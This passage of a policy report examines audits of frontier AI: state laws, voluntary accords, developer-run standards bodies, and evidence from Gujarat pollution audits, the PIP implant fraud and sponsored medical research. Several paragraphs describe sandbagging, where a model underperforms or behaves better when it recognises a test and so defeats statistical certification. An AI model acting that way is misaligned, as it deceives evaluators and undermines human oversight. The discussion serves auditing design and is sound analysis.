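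Illinois's SB 315 provides for yearly audits from 2028. Brundage and colleagues think that a yearly or half-yearly audit is about right for things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture and who has authority to stop a release. They also want separate reviews when a developer trains or releases a model, and automatic monitoring of settings that can change overnight. On that view, yearly audits are a sound minimum but not enough on their own, particularly when a company releases several models between audits.

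California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also leave out social harms, such as addiction to chatbots or encouragement of self-harm. An auditor who checked only for compliance with these state laws would have no reason to look for such harms. Brundage and colleagues judge that the two laws fully cover information security and partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour.

The White House accord of September 2026 includes an external auditor for the companies that signed it. The accord is voluntary, so a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that month for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. Separately, Anthropic pledged to admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company, and OpenAI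 said it would do the same.

An embedded evaluator could learn much more than a visiting one. An evaluator who is on site when managers decide to skip a test can ask why that day, whereas a yearly auditor has to find the decision in records that may not mention it. How useful the pledges are depends on terms the company can set, such as which meetings evaluators may attend, whether they may publish without permission, and whether the company can remove them. An evaluator who works beside the same people for years may also come to share their views.

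Australia has gone furthest towards compulsory rules. On 10 November 2026, after the break-in at its health website, the government announced that it would legislate for independent evaluation of frontier models, rapid reporting of incidents, and security controls throughout development. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that a new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the country's AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The government has not published a draft law, a starting date or the threshold at which a model counts as frontier AI, and it has not made clear who would choose and pay the evaluators. Developers could respond by keeping some models out of Australia, a smaller market than the United States or the EU.

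### Who chooses the examiner, and what a bad result costs

| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays the examiner | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own policy | The developer examines itself | Whatever the policy says, and the developer can rewrite it |
| METR, UK AISI and CAISI | The developer decides whom to admit; governments fund the two institutes | The developer decides |
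| AVERI's framework | The developer may pay at AAL-1 and AAL-2, but not at AAL-3 | An unfavourable report, which buyers, insurers or regulators may act on |
| Appia | Undecided | Nothing from Appia itself |
| SAFA | Undecided, though SAFA would set the auditors' qualifications | Undecided |
| White House accord | A voluntary commitment by the company | No legal penalty |
| Australian plan | Undecided | Possible penalties for breaking the legal duties |

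In every arrangement now in use, a developer can refuse an examiner and can release a model even after a bad result. Customers might force a change without any law. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the AI they buy, and that insurers offer better terms to businesses that use audited models. An insurer has an interest in accurate audits because it pays for accidents. But it will care mainly about harms that lead to a claim, and many victims of AI never find out what happened to them.

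### Should developers write the rules?

The best argument for a body like SAFA is that developers know more about frontier models than anyone else and can act faster than a legislature. Brundage and colleagues make a version of this case, arguing that most governments struggle to recruit and keep enough experts, adapt to new kinds of model, and keep up with private companies. The working group's doubts about CAISI's resources also support this argument. A developer's engineers also know where their own tests are weak, which an outside committee might take years to discover.

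This supports giving developers a large part in drafting technical methods, but it does not show that they should have the final say. Brundage and colleagues themselves conclude that a purely private system would be inadequate, and that governments should set minimum standards, supervise auditors and punish negligent ones. The companies' September plan for SAFA included none of these government roles.

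Developers might write lenient rules because they compete to release models quickly. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on companies' safety teams to narrow their work or approve a release early to meet a deadline. They also cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which happened after the American aviation regulator had for years left much of the certification work to the manufacturer. Stan reports that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI.

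Developers have some reason to want strict rules. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island set back the whole American nuclear industry, including companies with better safety records, and a disaster caused by one AI developer could do the same to its rivals. That risk would encourage SAFA's members to take dramatic accidents seriously. They would have much less reason to prevent harms that are slow, private or hard to trace, which would cost them money to prevent but wouldn't threaten the industry's future.

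Rules can also be easier for the founders to meet than for everyone else. If each developer had to buy a yearly AAL-2 audit for $1 million, the cost would be 0.1% of a $1 billion budget and 10% of a $10 million one. Developers of open models, which anyone can download, cannot monitor every copy or withdraw a dangerous version. Brundage and colleagues designed their framework for models that stay under the developer's control and say that only part of it applies to open ones. If SAFA copied it unchanged, open-model developers could fail for reasons unrelated to how dangerous their models are. Exempting them would not solve the problem, because open models could also be dangerous in ways the framework does not measure.

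Others object to any fixed standards at this stage, whoever writes them. The Center for Democracy and Technology supports outside assessment in principle, but says that evaluations which reliably measure what the assessor intended are still "notoriously difficult" to construct. Experts also disagree about which risks matter most and how they would arise. Brundage and colleagues note that test questions leak into training data, that a benchmark may not measure the ability it is named after, and that the results of deliberate attacks depend on the attackers' skill. They add that a model may perform below its ability when it is being tested, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

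Sandbagging is a particular problem for certifiers because the statistics of testing assume that a product behaves the same way during the test and afterwards, as a hair dryer does. Under the rule of three, 300 clean tests support a failure rate below 1% only if that assumption holds. If a model can recognise a test, 300 clean results may show only how it behaves in tests, and 3,000 more would not help. An auditor would need other evidence, such as from the model's inner workings or records of its behaviour in ordinary use, which is a strong argument for the deeper access that AVERI wants.

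A premature standard could do harm, because a developer that had passed a poor test might stop looking for the danger, and a court might treat the pass as proof of reasonable care. In 2025 the British government gave a similar reason for not certifying assurance processes. But waiting leaves in place the limits that developers have set for themselves.

Some requirements are much safer to set now than others. A standard could require evaluators to report how many attempts they allowed, which tools the model had and whether its safeguards were on. It could also require developers to report a break-in to its victim within a few days. Both rules would still make sense if the tests changed next year. But a rule that a model is safe if it completes fewer than half of a particular set of hacking tasks could be out of date before it was adopted.

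## Who pays: evidence from factories, breast implants and sponsored research

AVERI wants someone other than the developer to pay for the most thorough audits of frontier models. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would make AI audits more honest, but economists have tested a similar change on factories in western India. Further evidence comes from medicine, where a certifier missed a fraud for years and dozens of studies have examined how sponsors affect research.

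### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting factories in the state to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollutants in its waste water and smoke, and sent the results to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. To limit the conflict of interest, the court barred audit firms from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its licence.

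The low price of audits suggested that the safeguards had failed. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although an honest one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Some reports sold for as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. At those prices, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with the regulator, which began in 2009. It covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

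- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

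At plants that still paid their own auditors, the repeat readings found far more violations than the auditors had reported. Auditors put 7% of plants over the legal limit for particulates, an air pollutant, while the colleges put 59% over it. Auditors also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. An auditor inventing a reading has reason to choose a narrow pass, because it is less likely to attract the regulator's attention than a very clean result.

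Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and the same firms reported more pollution when the plant was not paying them, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors moving to the new scheme.

Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and the dirtiest plants improved most. They had good reason to, because the regulator punished serious violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten.

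This is strong evidence that auditors' incentives affect their verdicts, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package and argue that each part depends on the others. Without repeat checks, a plant could bribe the auditor it had been assigned. If plants could choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business. A fee below the cost of measuring would tempt even a randomly assigned auditor to invent readings.

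The package also left some problems in place. Under the new rules, auditors still reported that 39% of plants narrowly met the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the repeat readings. About three in ten plants submitted no audit at all in a given year, whichever rules applied.

Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. J-PAL, the economists' research network, presents this as an expansion of the tested reforms. But 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, reported in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the regulator had still not introduced repeat measurements on site. It is unclear whether the reforms work as well without them. I expect them to work less well, because an auditor who knows that nobody will return to the plant has much less to fear from taking a bribe.

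### PIP and its certifier

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold nearly a million breast implants between 2001 and 2010. To sell them in Europe, it needed certification from its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, a German company separate from TÜV AUSTRIA. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*, TÜV Rheinland carried out 13 checks on PIP's premises between October 1997 and January 2010 and found no breach of the regulations. But according to France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), criminal investigators later established that PIP had been using an unauthorised gel since October 2002. The gel was a cheap industrial silicone. About 30,000 women in France had PIP implants, and more than 18,000 of them had them removed.

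PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system. The auditors looked at sterilisation, purchase orders for raw materials, and how PIP handled complaints and reports of harm. They did not have to analyse the gel inside the implants.

Auditors could have detected the fraud from the purchase orders alone. In another ruling on the same day, the Cour de cassation (2023) held that PIP's recorded purchases of approved gel were too small for the number of implants it made. PIP bought no approved gel in 2004. Suppose a factory makes 100,000 implants a year with 300 grams of gel in each. It needs 30 tonnes of gel, so if its accounts show purchases of only eight tonnes, an auditor can see that something is wrong. PIP hadn't hidden its purchase figures, and the auditors had access to the accounts that contained them.

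The record of 13 checks without a breach is misleading, because the auditors had recorded large, repeated departures from the approved quality system. A French subcontractor in the TÜV Rheinland group played them down and recommended keeping the certification. The court also found that the subcontractor had grown steadily closer to PIP.

The courts took more than a decade to decide who was responsible. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. According to CMS's *PIP-case* (2017), a German court dismissed her claim in 2013, and an appeal court agreed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's highest court what the law required of a notified body.

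In *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that, under the rules of the time, a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But once the body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take "all the steps necessary" to meet its obligations. The court added that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices, and left national law to decide when those people could claim damages.

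French courts disagreed at first. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court reversed the decision. The Cour de cassation annulled that reversal in 2018, according to a summary by the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021), which reheard the case and upheld the certifier's liability. In a separate case, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) allowed claims from 13,456 women. It rejected 6,205 others because their documents did not prove they had the certified model.

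The Paris court had limited the certifier's liability to the period from September 2006 to April 2010, as Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP* reports. In 2023 the Cour de cassation faulted the starting date, since the missing purchases of gel would have justified a surprise visit years earlier. The court also ruled that women and distributors outside the EU could claim compensation, because the European mark had given them confidence too. Rulings in 2024 again held that the certifier could be liable for not carrying out inspections that might have revealed the defect, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*.

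In January 2026, the Toulon court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay 371 women final compensation of between €6,000 and €47,000 each, as Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos* reports. Earlier judgments had awarded only advances. The women's lawyer expected more such decisions over the next two years.

The PIP case is weaker evidence about payment than the Gujarat experiment. PIP paid its certifier, and the certifier's group was too lenient, but nobody can know whether the same auditors would have been stricter on a government salary. They might still have grown close to a company they visited for 12 years. The case shows more clearly that an audit of paperwork can miss a fraud when the auditors do not compare the documents with each other.

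### What carries over to AI audits

Comparing quantities carries over well to AI audits. AVERI's framework would let an auditor add up a developer's chip-hours, the same kind of check that PIP's auditors should have made on the gel. Auditors working under ISO/IEC 42001 could make similar comparisons on a smaller scale. If a developer's release log lists 40 updates and its safety-test file covers 31, the auditor should ask about the other nine.

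An AI company could also swap its product, as PIP did, and software makes this much easier. PIP had to buy, store and pump tonnes of the wrong gel, whereas a company can replace the model behind a chatbot in minutes and leave no physical evidence. To detect this, an auditor would need access to the servers or a reliable record of which version answered each user.

Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its filters for the day. A language model that recognises a test and behaves better creates a similar problem, even if nobody at the company planned it. The colleges' visits were unannounced, and the nearest equivalent for AI is probably to examine a random sample of records from ordinary use, with safeguards for users' privacy.

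Repeat checks are harder to interpret for AI than they were in Gujarat, where each pollutant had a legal limit and could be measured with standard equipment. Two honest testers of a chatbot may disagree because they chose different questions or have different views of what is harmful. They can still compare results if they first agree on the domain, the grading rules and the version of the chatbot. Suppose one tester finds no failures in 300 questions and another finds six in 300. If both were equally likely to find each failure, the chance that the second tester would find all six would be only 1 in 64. One such result would justify a closer look at the first tester, and a pattern of them across many products would justify much stronger action.

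AI lacks some of the conditions present in Gujarat. The experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year. Singapore has five accredited testers, and few organisations anywhere can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. Random assignment does little when there are only two or three candidates, particularly if one used to work for the developer. Gujarat's factories also faced a regulator that could shut them down, whereas a developer that can refuse or ignore an audit has less reason to fix anything.

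It is also unclear how far the certifier's liability would extend to AI. The EU court was interpreting medical-device law, and a court might read the AI Act's rules for notified bodies in a similar way, but those rules cover few AI systems. UL Solutions limits what it owes for a wrong UL 3115 certificate to the fees its customer has paid. This limit would not necessarily bind an injured user, since the women in France were not customers of PIP's certifier and sued outside any contract. But the user would first have to prove that the AI caused the harm, which is often much harder than showing which implant a surgeon used.

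### Four ways a sponsor can affect research

It matters who pays researchers, as well as who pays certifiers, because what people know about a risk depends on research. A sponsor can influence the choice of topic, the method, the conclusions and whether the results are published. For example, a drug company might fund a trial of its painkiller but none of physiotherapy, or compare the drug with too small a dose of a rival. The researchers might praise the drug despite mediocre results, or the company might never publish a trial that went badly.

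The best evidence comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by the medical research reviewer Cochrane, combines 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Its main figures are *risk ratios*, which show how many times as often something happened in the sponsored studies as in the others.

| What the reviewers compared | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
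|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results favoured the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Conclusions favoured the sponsor's product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Results on harms favoured the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 | Very low |
| Conclusions agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 | Not stated |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies had favourable results, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did. The figure for harms is too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction.

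The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on randomisation, follow-up and selective reporting, and better on *blinding*, which means concealing who received which treatment. A reader who checked only these points would miss the difference in results. Lisa Bero, the senior author, called the review "definitive evidence" of bias, according to the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017). Her description is somewhat stronger than the review's own grades for the quality of the evidence. The pattern is well established, but its cause is less certain, because companies may also choose to sponsor trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work.

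Readers also cannot use the ratios to separate the four kinds of influence. Suppose a company runs 20 honest trials and ten turn out well. It publishes those ten and half of the rest. Readers will see ten good results in 15, or 67%, when the true share is 50%. The ratio is 1.33, about the size Cochrane found, even though no published paper contains a false number.

The lower agreement between results and conclusions suggests, more specifically, that some sponsored researchers interpret their data generously, though only six papers support this. Readers can guard against such interpretations by reading the results before the summary.

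### Company money in AI research

The evidence on AI is much thinner and mostly concerns which topics get researched. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) compares technology companies' funding of academic work on AI ethics with the tobacco industry's funding of health research, and finds "cause for concern". The comparison shows how a company could benefit from friendly academics, but it can't show that the money changed their conclusions. Tobacco is also an extreme case, since no honest research programme was going to find cigarettes safe.

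Companies can also influence academics without giving them grants. *Big Tech Companies Impact on Research at the Faculty of Information Technology* (2022) says that many AI researchers depend on companies for computing power and data. It says there is no evidence that company-funded academics must follow the companies' internal guidelines, but that companies probably consider public relations when they approve grants. The study looked at one faculty, so its findings may not hold elsewhere.

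*Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) tries to measure how much research on language technology relies on industry's models and contributions. Such reliance can limit which questions researchers can ask, but a researcher can also use a company's model to show how badly it works. The paper also cites a 2005 study in which industry-funded academics published more and found that their funding opened up more novel and interesting topics. The funding may not have caused the higher output, because companies may prefer to fund academics who were already productive.

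*Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) notes that medical journals require authors to name their funders, and that conflicts of interest often influence people without their being aware of it. Disclosure therefore helps readers but may not change how a researcher thinks.

None of these works compares how often sponsored and independent AI studies favour the sponsor, as Cochrane's reviewers did for drug studies. One reason may be that a favourable result is harder to define for AI. It is obvious which result of a painkiller trial would be good for the drug's maker, but a study of bias in hiring software may not name any company's product.

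### Did the funders steer CASMI and York?

Neither UL nor Lloyd's Register Foundation sells a language model, so they differ from a technology company that pays for research on its own products. But both have ties to inspection businesses, which would benefit if people came to believe that AI needs independent assessment and that assessors can do it well. A finding that nobody can usefully certify a chatbot would suit them least. They have an interest in the finding that personality tests for hiring are unreliable, though it may still be true.

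UL's institute helps lead CASMI, but its role in choosing research topics is only partly public. CASMI's *Call for Proposals* for its second round of projects, due to start in January 2023, set priorities in data, algorithms, interaction with users, and evaluation. It warned that some work was less likely to be funded, including theoretical research on ethics and on the formal properties of machine learning. CASMI wanted results that people could put into practice, so a philosopher who doubted that safety could be reduced to tools and metrics would probably not have applied.

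CASMI's team checked whether proposals were eligible, an advisory panel reviewed them, and the centre's Executive Committee made the final choice. The criteria included intellectual merit, the urgency of the problem and a connection to CASMI's "research vision and mission". The call does not list the members of the panel or the committee, so it is unclear how many votes UL had. It also contains no conflict-of-interest rule for those judging the proposals.

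The winners had "full autonomy to execute their research initiative". They sent quarterly reports to the Executive Committee, and projects longer than a year had to show enough progress to keep their funding. CASMI intended them to make their results public "to the extent possible", which leaves room for exceptions. The call does not state whether UL could delay or prevent publication. The answer may be in the master agreement between UL and Northwestern, which governed the awards.

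CASMI advertised the call widely, including in a post to a mailing list for women in machine learning five weeks before the deadline (CASMI, 2022). By then it was already funding projects at New York University, MIT and three other universities, but it is unclear how CASMI had chosen them.

UL sets topics more directly in some of its other grants, though it at least announces them publicly. Digital Safety Research Institute's *Independent Digital Risk Assessment* sought partners in 2024 to help create digital safety labels for the public, which is close to UL's traditional business. UL Research Institutes' *Discoveries in Safety Grants*, which covers the broader programme, says the institutes direct the focus areas. The latest round offered up to $200,000 a year for up to three years and was open to companies as well as universities (UL Research Institutes, 2025).

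The York programme's funders, total budget and 26 demonstrator projects are public. It is unclear who wrote its funding calls, whether the Foundation had a vote on the projects, what the contracts required about publication, or how York handled conflicts of interest. York has published many papers and gives its methods away, which counts against the Foundation wanting to keep findings private, though published papers cannot show whether anything went unpublished.

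UL Research Institutes' *ULRI Takes Aim at Emerging Global Safety Challenges With Science Research Funding* reports that Christopher Cramer of UL spoke of building partnerships with organisations that have "aligned interests", a clue to how it may select whom to fund. If a funder picks people who already agree with it, their work will match its aims even if it never interferes. To distinguish selection from steering, someone would have to compare the work of winners with that of applicants who narrowly missed an award, before and after the decision.

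Suppose that before a funder's call for proposals, 30% of the papers by both the eventual winners and the applicants who narrowly lost were about measuring safety. Three years later, the share is 60% among the winners and 45% among the narrow losers. The field has moved by about 15 points, and the grants account for roughly another 15. If the winners had been at 60% before the call and stayed there, the funder would have found people who already shared its interests. The baseline period has to end before the funder announces its topics, because applicants adapt their proposals to a call.

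Even the extra 15 points would not prove that anyone had changed their mind, because the winners may always have wanted to study measurement and finally been able to afford it. Researchers could test whether money affects conclusions by giving the same data and question to teams with and without UL grants, having each team record its method first, and comparing the answers.

CASMI made only eight awards in its second round, too few for a useful comparison of winners and losers. Its Executive Committee was also choosing a balanced set of projects, so the two groups may have differed in ways unrelated to quality. UL could solve both problems by pooling several years of grants and drawing lots among proposals that reviewers rated about equally. Until a funder does something like this, there is no good evidence either way on whether UL or the Foundation changed what researchers concluded.

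The funders most visibly influenced the choice of topics here, and that may have done some good. CASMI paid for work on tutoring people with low literacy and on recommendations for people with mental illnesses, which a company racing to release a better model has little commercial reason to fund. Its call also favoured involving the communities that AI affects. York's funders paid for years of work on safety arguments when most AI research was about performance. But other questions received nothing from these programmes, and a reader who relied on them alone would get a lopsided view of AI's dangers.

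### Remedies, and who uses them

| Remedy | Closest use in AI |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of examiners | None in UL 3115, ISO/IEC 42001, BSI's tests or Singapore's scheme |
| Payment by someone other than the party examined | Governments fund the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI; AVERI proposes outside payment for its AAL-3 audits |
| Repeat checks by a separate team | Accreditation bodies can watch a certifier at work; AVERI proposes separate inspection teams for AAL-4 |
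| Open calls for research | CASMI's second round and UL's current grants |
| Methods and pass criteria fixed in advance | The AI Act requires thresholds set before testing; the Linz method requires a sample size chosen before testing |

Most of these safeguards are partial. A government institute does not depend on a developer's fee but still needs the developer's permission to test. An accreditation assessor who watches an audit sees auditors who know they are being watched. In Gujarat, the colleges measured emissions from the same smokestacks again without warning, which is a much better check on whether the first reading was accurate.

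Repeat checks would probably be the most useful addition for products already on sale. An accreditation body could keep the exact version of each product that a certifier tested and send a random fifth of the products to another laboratory. A certifier that invented ten results would then have about an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked. The second laboratory would need new test questions and could not compete with the certifier for customers, just as the engineering colleges did not compete with the auditors they checked.

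A pool could pay for this through a levy on every certificate, so that no customer could save money by choosing a lenient certifier. It would also have to pay testers enough to do the work properly. If it paid $20,000 for a test that costs $60,000 to do well, testers would have the same reason to cut corners as Gujarat's auditors did. If the largest developers controlled the body running the pool, the conflict of interest would move to that body.

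Open calls widen the choice of researchers, but they don't prevent a funder from defining the question narrowly or rejecting critics. Funders could publish the names of their reviewers, the reasons for their choices and the contract terms that govern publication of the results. Requiring this would add paperwork to small grants, though most of the documents presumably already exist.

A *registered protocol* is a plan that researchers deposit with an independent registry before they collect data. It states the question, the method and how they will judge the result, so others can see whether they later depart from the plan or never publish the study. For AI, a tester could register the product version, the number of questions, the grading rules and the pass mark. The AI Act's thresholds and the Linz sample sizes give some of the same protection, but a company can keep them private. A public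 registry would also show how many tests a product failed before it passed, which none of the certificates now requires its holder to disclose.
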